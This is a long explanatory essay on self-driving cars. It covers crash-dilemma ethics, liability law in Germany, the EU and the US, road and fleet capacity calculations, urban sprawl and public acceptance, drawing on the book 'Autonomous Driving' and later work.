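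In their worked example, a pedestrian steps out on a road with a double yellow line, too close for braking alone to prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If a vehicle is approaching, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. Under the 2016 ranking, which put pedestrians first, the car would have swerved into the other vehicle.

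The answer for a blocked lane has also changed. Some traffic codes let drivers cross the line to get around an obstruction, and under those codes the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as one. Otherwise, the car has to wait, and its developer should raise the issue with the regulator. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict obedience may make the cars less useful than human drivers who bend the rules. The benefit is that changing the traffic code would change how the cars actually drive.

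These principles are easier to build than a harm calculation and probably easier to defend in court. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. But the principles don't take into account how many people could be hurt. If five pedestrians stepped out and a single cyclist were coming the other way, the car would still brake towards the five rather than swerve towards the cyclist. The protected distance also applies to objects, so on a literal reading the car isn't allowed to scrape an empty parked car to save a child. D'Amato and colleagues admit that the outcomes won't always be the best possible.

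Lin's scenario at the crossing is also a problem for the engineers' version of the duty. By turning right, the car breaks no traffic rule and goes nowhere near the children, so a minimum distance around the car would not stop it from exposing them to the truck. A court might well find a breach of duty there, but under the engineers' version there would be none. Gerdes and Thornton had noted in 2016 that a car could avoid one accident but make another inevitable, and suggested that communication between vehicles and suitable constraints could prevent this.

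### The ball between the parked cars

Maurer's later project on ethical values turned to ordinary driving. The Daimler and Benz Foundation's *Value-based decision-making*, a report on the project's work in 2020, lists safety, mobility, comfort and compliance with traffic law as the values at stake. On a simulated town street, the car is about to pass a row of parked vehicles when a ball rolls out from between them. An oncoming vehicle leaves little room to swerve.

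Learner drivers hear about this case at driving school. They know that children run after balls, so they slow down when they see a ball, even if no child is in sight. A car that only follows fixed rules needs a rule for this exact situation, and engineers can't write one for everything that may happen on a street. Maurer's group therefore wanted the car to derive new rules from what it knows. A ball suggests a child, a child may run into the road, and a collision would violate the value of safety. The car turns this conclusion into limits for its motion planner, such as a lower top speed or a greater distance from the spot where a child may be hidden. For a few seconds, it puts safety ahead of comfort and mobility. At the end of 2020, the group still had to combine the parts into a working system and test it, so the project had not yet shown that a car could reason like this reliably.

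In his chapter on regulation in *Autonomous Driving*, Bryant Walker Smith calculates the speed from which a car can stop for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb 3 metres to the side of its path. The pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second, so the car has about 2.1 seconds to stop. A human driver who takes 1 second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that time from about 20 km/h. An automated car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can do so from about 40 km/h. Smith concludes that driving more slowly would prevent some of the popular dilemmas, though not all.

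Maurer's approach therefore has an advantage over the other two, since it applies on every trip and may prevent the emergency. Lin could reply that some emergencies will remain, and that somebody has to justify the weights a car gives to different values. Gerdes could object to treating legality as one value among four, since he now thinks that neither cars nor programmers should choose which laws to follow. Maurer's group could answer that the law requires a "reasonable" speed without specifying what is reasonable when a ball appears, so engineers have to balance safety against mobility anyway. Gerdes can also object to Lin's scenarios because no car has enough information to predict who would survive a crash. Lin can answer that the scenarios are thought experiments meant to test principles, and that they do so even if they never happen. The duty of care and the ball example fit together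 fairly well, because the first limits what a car may do to others and the second helps it stay within that limit. Neither settles what a car should do when it can't avoid hitting one of two people to whom it owes the same duty.

### Who would pay

Under German law, victims can claim compensation even if no human was driving. In the book's chapter on German law, Tom Gasser explains that a vehicle's keeper, the person who uses it and pays for its upkeep, has to compensate people for harm it causes, whoever was at fault. The only exception is force majeure. A wrong decision by the software counts as a technical failure, so this rule already covers driverless cars. The rules on drivers' liability and traffic offences don't cover them, because those rules presuppose a human action.

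Gasser could not settle how much of the loss should pass from the keeper to the manufacturer. If every wrong decision by the car is a product defect, the manufacturer will almost always be liable too. But some accidents may result from the traffic system itself, such as the speed at which cars normally pass pedestrians. Gasser wanted researchers to examine this before courts blamed the product. Courts would also need data recorded by the car, since its passengers may not have been watching the road.

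Gasser disagrees with Lin about dilemmas. He argues that a programmer only sets abstract criteria and does not target anyone, so the danger is of the same kind as in today's traffic. This argument is more convincing for a criterion such as "protect pedestrians" than for "hit the rider with the helmet". He adds that German constitutional law forbids trading one life against another, so it does not determine what a car should do when it has to hit one of two people. Germany's 2021 act on Level 4 cars has since settled part of the question by forbidding the cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

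Manufacturers face a greater liability risk in the United States. Stephen Wu's chapter, *Product Liability Issues in the U.S. and Associated Risk Management*, explains that in most states, victims can claim without proving that anyone was careless. They must show that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it left the seller, and that the defect caused their injury. They can sue almost everyone in the supply chain, from the maker of a part to the retailer. What counts as defective remains unsettled, because some states use the expectations of an ordinary consumer and others weigh a design's risks against its benefits. A driverless car that prevented many crashes but sometimes made a mistake no human would make might be considered defective under the consumer test but not under the risk-benefit test.

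Wu attributes the largest awards to angry juries. Ford had calculated that adding an $11 part to protect the Pinto's fuel tank would cost more in total than the value of the lives it would save. A jury awarded a badly burned 13-year-old more than $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and the courts later cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. A cost function that weighs a collision against a delay could anger a jury in a similar way, which is a practical argument for constraints. Wu advises design teams to imagine defending their decisions before a jury and to keep good records. In his chapter, Thomas Winkle recommends learning from past liability cases while a car is still in development. Those cases are an imperfect guide, since nearly all concern cars with drivers.

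Smith is more concerned with the victims. He distinguishes between reducing physical danger and shifting the financial loss between parties, which doesn't reduce the injury. If legislators shield manufacturers from lawsuits to encourage automation, victims will bear the loss unless insurance covers them. At the time, California required companies testing driverless cars to have $5 million in insurance, but ordinary drivers needed only $15,000 for the injury or death of one person. Smith wanted higher requirements for all vehicles. He also considers making carmakers pay for every crash involving their cars, including those caused by the driver. This would give them a strong reason to replace bad drivers with software, though Smith doubts that any legislature would require it. He leaves open how society should divide the risk while its size is unknown.

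### Liability law in 2026

German law still spreads the loss much as Gasser described. According to Bergmann (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles Liability*, the driver is liable for negligence, the owner is liable without fault, the manufacturer is liable for defects, and the insurer compensates the victim. The driver's share of the liability shrinks as automation increases. The German authorities give the driver of a Level 3 car 10 seconds to take over, a quarter of the longest time Lin mentions.

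The revised EU Product Liability Directive will make it easier to pass the loss on to manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so cars sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules. It expressly treats software as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defects caused by an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. It may also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove. These rules help with Gasser's problem of proof, but a court still has to decide which of a car's decisions were defective.

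The United States has no comparable national law, and its courts have decided little about driverless cars. In 2018, General Motors settled with a motorcyclist hit by one of its self-driving cars, which left the legal questions unanswered. A California law that took effect in July 2026 partly addresses traffic offences by allowing police to issue a notice of non-compliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

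In the best-known recent verdict, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla in August 2025 to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving a car that still needed a driver. Its Autopilot system was switched on, and the driver had been reaching for his phone. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, but a driverless car would have no driver to share the blame.

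## What driverless cars would do to travel, traffic and public trust

Driverless cars could increase a city's traffic even if they are safe and somebody pays for their crashes. Much depends on whether people buy the cars or hail them, and therefore on who introduces them first. Sven Beiker's chapter in *Autonomous Driving* describes three ways they could reach the road.

Carmakers were taking the "evolutionary" route, adding assistance functions one by one until the driver has nothing left to do. Their cars work on any motorway but at first automate only part of the driving. IT companies favoured a "revolutionary" route, going straight to a driverless car that works only in a limited area. On the "transformative" route, start-ups and transport operators run slow vehicles around a shopping mall or between homes and the nearest station, and passengers summon them by phone.

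Beiker expected the slow local vehicles first, then robotaxis, and private cars last. A private car has to work for any layperson in any place, while technicians can inspect a fleet every day. New technology also spreads slowly among private cars. Anti-lock brakes and stability control took 15 to 20 years to become at least an option on all new cars, and replacing the cars already on the road takes about another 20. Carmakers also have reason to be cautious because one unsafe product can damage a brand built up over decades, whereas a start-up has little reputation to lose.

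### Shared cars and public transport

In 2014, customers of carsharing services such as Car2Go picked up a car wherever they found one and left it anywhere in the operating area. Barbara Lenz and Eva Fraedrich report in their chapter that each car was in use for only 68 to 78 minutes a day, and that a car left outside the busy districts could sit unused for hours.

Lenz and Fraedrich conclude that valet parking would change carsharing more than full automation with a driver on board, because the car could come to the customer and leave on its own. The operator could then keep its depots on cheap land. The vehicle on demand could do the same and would probably replace taxis. The two researchers doubt that passengers would care much about working or napping on board, because an average rental lasted only half an hour.

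Public transport could become more like a taxi service. In suburbs and the countryside, small vehicles could collect passengers at agreed times and take them to the railway, without a fixed route or timetable. Lenz and Fraedrich left open what this would cost. They saw no sign that people were giving up their own cars, as the number of vehicles in Germany had grown by about 500,000 in a year.

By their figures, between 38% and 50% of Car2Go and DriveNow customers in four German cities held a season ticket for public transport, compared with 33% of city dwellers nationally. This suggests a risk that a more convenient service would attract people from trains as well as from cars. In a later doctoral dissertation based on user studies, Pakusch found that automating services such as carsharing may move people out of private cars only to a small extent, and expected rebound effects.

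### How many cars a road could carry

Bernhard Friedrich calculates how many cars an hour could use a motorway lane. Each car takes up the time gap to the car in front, T, plus the time it needs to cover its own space on the road. That space, L, is the car's length plus a minimum clearance, and v is the speed:

C = 3600 / (T + L/v)

Friedrich sets the speed v at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), typical for a motorway at capacity, and L at 7.5 metres. Human drivers in dense traffic keep an average gap of 1.15 seconds, so a lane carries about 2,420 cars an hour. If driverless cars kept a gap of 0.5 seconds, the lane could carry about 4,300, or 78% more.

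The gain is much smaller while people still drive some of the cars. Friedrich also considers that driverless cars may have to stay 0.9 seconds behind a human driver so as not to harass them. His formulas give these capacities in cars per hour:

| Share of driverless cars | 0.5-second gap behind every car | 0.9-second gap behind human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,420 | 2,420 |
| 20% | 2,650 | 2,530 |
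| 50% | 3,100 | 2,850 |
| 80% | 3,720 | 3,490 |
| 100% | 4,300 | 4,300 |

If driverless cars keep the more considerate gap, a lane in which they make up a fifth of the cars gains less than 5% in capacity, and a 5% rise in traffic would use that up. Friedrich therefore thinks reserved lanes could be justified, but only once there are enough driverless cars to fill them.

Friedrich's predicted gain in motorway capacity depends on the half-second gap between cars. He defends it by pointing out that up to 20% of drivers already follow that closely in some conditions. But Peter Wagner's chapter gives 0.9 seconds as the legal minimum for human drivers in Germany, and the usual advice, to keep half the speedometer reading in metres, amounts to 1.8 seconds. At that gap, Friedrich's formula gives only 1,680 cars an hour, 30% below the figure for human drivers. If manufacturers programmed their cars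 to follow the advice, as their lawyers might well insist, the cars would make motorway jams worse.

Driverless cars could also help prevent jams. When dense traffic breaks down, a motorway loses roughly a tenth of its capacity, because drivers leave the jam with longer gaps than they kept before it. Cars that signal to one another when they are about to brake could keep the flow stable. Friedrich assumes that fully automated traffic would avoid the loss altogether, though he doesn't test this.

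On city streets, he estimates that driverless cars would raise capacity at traffic lights by about 40%, but the values he lists give a gain of only 20%. Cars cross the stop line at 22.5 km/h, so each takes 1.2 seconds to clear the space it occupies. Human drivers leave a further gap of 0.6 seconds and driverless cars 0.3, for totals of 1.8 and 1.5 seconds per car. To reach 40%, driverless cars would also have to pull away faster, crossing the line at about 27 km/h.

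### How many shared cars a city would need

Private cars stand parked more than 90% of the time, so a city could manage with far fewer if people shared them. The difficulty is that trips are lopsided. In the morning, for example, shared cars would pile up in business districts and run out in residential ones. Human-driven carsharing needs staff to move them back, but driverless cars can return empty on their own. Marco Pavone's chapter calls this rebalancing and calculates the smallest fleet that can keep up with demand:

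m > λ · (d_trip + d_empty) / v

Here m is the number of cars, λ the number of trips requested per hour, d_trip the average trip length, v the average speed, and d_empty the shortest average distance that a car must drive empty to get back to where people want it. For example, 10,000 trips an hour, each 5 km long and driven at 30 km/h, would require at least 1,667 cars if no car ever drove empty, and at least 2,000 if each trip required 1 km of empty driving.

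A fleet of the minimum size would leave people waiting far too long. To find an acceptable size, Pavone treats the city as a network of stations where customers arrive at random. He adds "virtual customers", whose trips represent the movement of empty cars. A computer chooses these trips so that cars are equally available everywhere, and simulations then give the waiting times.

For Manhattan, he used the 439,950 taxi trips made within the borough on 1 March 2012 and grouped their start and end points into 100 stations. About 8,000 driverless cars, 70% of the number of taxis working there, could give passengers a 95% chance of finding a car at once during the evening peak. The average wait at the busiest time was 2.5 minutes.

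Pavone calculated how many shared cars could replace all private ones in Singapore. The minimum was 92,693, or one for every 12 households. He concluded that a fleet about a third the size of the existing 779,890 passenger vehicles could meet the whole population's needs. But with 250,000 cars, about that many, people waited up to half an hour at peak times. Cutting the wait to under 15 minutes took 300,000 cars.

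Pavone also estimates that a shared service would cost a user in Singapore $17,522 a year, compared with $32,622 for a private car. Nearly two thirds of this saving comes from the monetary value he assigns to users' time. He values an hour of riding in a driverless car at 20% of the median wage but an hour of driving in free-flowing traffic at 50%, and assumes a wait of about five minutes. Someone who waits 15 minutes every morning, or gets carsick when reading, would save less.

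Neither city study includes congestion. A smaller fleet doesn't necessarily mean less traffic, because the shared cars cover the same passenger trips and also drive empty between them. In a separate simulation of 500 random demand patterns on a road network, Pavone found that the empty cars mostly used quieter roads and rarely added traffic to the busiest one. This is encouraging, but the network had only nine stations, and the simulation didn't include the extra trips that better service might attract.

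### Parking and sprawl

Dirk Heinrichs considers what would happen if the number of trips did grow. He compares a city of privately owned driverless cars with one where driverless taxis feed the railways. The taxis would free a lot of space because they would drive on to the next passenger instead of parking. Private cars would still need parking, but they could drop their owners off and park themselves in a shared garage. Developers of parking robots estimate that the robots can fit up to 60% more cars into the same area.

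Private driverless cars would also make it easier to live far from work. About 60% of German employees covered by social insurance already worked outside their home municipality, and employed people spent about half an hour travelling each way. If they could read or work on the journey, more of them might accept a longer one in exchange for a cheaper house with a garden. They would then travel further and fill some of the road space freed by shorter gaps between cars. Municipalities would have to pay for new roads and neighbourhoods. Denser traffic would be harder to cross on foot, and Heinrichs thinks cities might need underpasses or bridges.

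He could not say which effect would be larger, because nobody knew what the cars would cost or whether people would share them. He expected space savings only once most vehicles were automated, so a city could have the extra traffic for years before it gained any land.

### What people accept

During the project, Ingo Wolf used a questionnaire to find out how people picture the four use cases. He started from the concept of the mental model, which is psychologists' term for the knowledge and experience a person uses to understand a machine. Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car at the time, so the answers are expectations that may change after a first ride.

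Lenz and Fraedrich treat acceptance as a concept with several dimensions, and Fleischer and Schippl, in *Gesellschaftliche Aspekte des automatisierten Fahrens*, build on their work. They list six hopes that recur in the German debate. One is that the technology will keep the country's car industry competitive. The other five concern travel, and each has a corresponding danger:

| Hope | Danger |
|---|---|
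| Fewer crashes | Hackers take over cars or make them send false information |
| Smoother and cheaper traffic | Lower costs attract more cars |
| Mobility for children and people who cannot drive | Extra trips and empty cars |
| Time to work, read or sleep | Longer commutes and more sprawl |
| Better public transport | Private cars become more attractive too and draw passengers from buses |

Somebody may therefore trust the car and still oppose it because of what it would do to the neighbourhood. Fleischer and Schippl criticise surveys that ask about "the" autonomous car, since the answers are hard to interpret. In November 2021, their research group asked 2,001 people in Germany aged 16 or over, half by telephone and half online, how comfortable they would feel in seven situations. These ranged from riding alone in their own car on the motorway to sharing a half-full driverless tram. Two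 of the situations differed only in whether a remote operator constantly monitored a rented car, so the survey can separate trust in the car from trust in the operator.

Armin Grunwald's chapter argues that people judge a risk by who bears it, who benefits and who decides, as well as by its size. He calls this arrangement of roles a "risk constellation". The buyer of an interstate pilot chooses the risk, enjoys the benefit and is exposed to the risk while riding in the car. With a vehicle on demand, a company decides and earns the fares, while a pedestrian who never uses the service bears part of the risk.

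Wachenfeld and Winner's accepted risk ratio can't show this difference. If automation prevents 100 deaths a year and causes 20, the ratio is 0.2 regardless of who dies. If the 100 would have been drivers and the 20 are pedestrians, pedestrians have good reason to object, even though the roads are much safer overall. A regulator who wanted their consent would need to calculate the ratio separately for each group.

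*Self-Driving Cars: Risk Constellation and Acceptance Issues*, a later article (2018), argues that if economic competition rushes the cars onto the road, it may endanger road users and undermine acceptance of the technology. Beiker's start-up with no reputation to lose is a problem from this point of view, because the public may blame driverless cars in general for one company's crash.

### The use cases and the debate since 2015

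The vehicle on demand has come furthest, with robotaxis such as Waymo's in San Francisco following Beiker's revolutionary route of starting without a driver in a limited area. Motorway automation has followed the evolutionary route. Level 3 cars drive themselves on some motorways, but unlike the user of the interstate pilot, their drivers can't sleep. Valet parking has begun in places prepared for it, such as a garage at Stuttgart airport, where German authorities approved a driverless system from Bosch and Mercedes in November 2022. The project's version would also have used public streets. As of October 2025, no carmaker was selling a private car that could drive itself on nearly every road.

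That month, Lenz looked back at the book in an interview, MOIA's *Automation offers a key opportunity to improve public transport* (2025). She said much of it still held true. The biggest change was in awareness, as almost half of the people surveyed at the time of the book had never heard of autonomous driving. The debate had been mainly about private cars, but public transport had since become central to it, partly because of a shortage of drivers. Lenz expects automation to make evening and rural services more frequent and flexible, which could persuade people to leave their cars at home.

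She considers safety the first condition for acceptance and short waits the second. In pilot projects, she has met many people who are eager for the services to start and aren't worried about the technology. People who volunteer for a trial are probably keener than others, and MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary that runs shared shuttles, has an interest in publishing good news about them. Her point about waiting fits Pavone's results for Singapore, where the size of the fleet determined whether the service was tolerable or poor.

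Researchers have also taken up Heinrichs's questions about cities. For *Autonomous driving, the built environment and policy implications*, Fraedrich, Heinrichs and colleagues surveyed and interviewed German transport planners about whether different kinds of driverless car would fit their cities' existing objectives. The Daimler and Benz Foundation funded a larger follow-up, AVENUE21, at the Vienna University of Technology. According to the foundation's *Ladenburg Research Networks*, the team began with London, Vienna and the Randstad in the Netherlands, and examined how six long-term trends, including ageing populations and changing values, affect European cities and their surroundings. It then developed scenarios for introducing automated traffic in an ecologically and economically sound way.

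The project led to two open-access books. Mitteregger, Stickler and colleagues (2022) discuss how automated and connected traffic may develop in urban Europe. *AVENUE21. Planning and Policy Considerations for an Age of Automated Mobility* (Mitteregger, Bruck and colleagues, 2023) covers how planners and politicians can respond.
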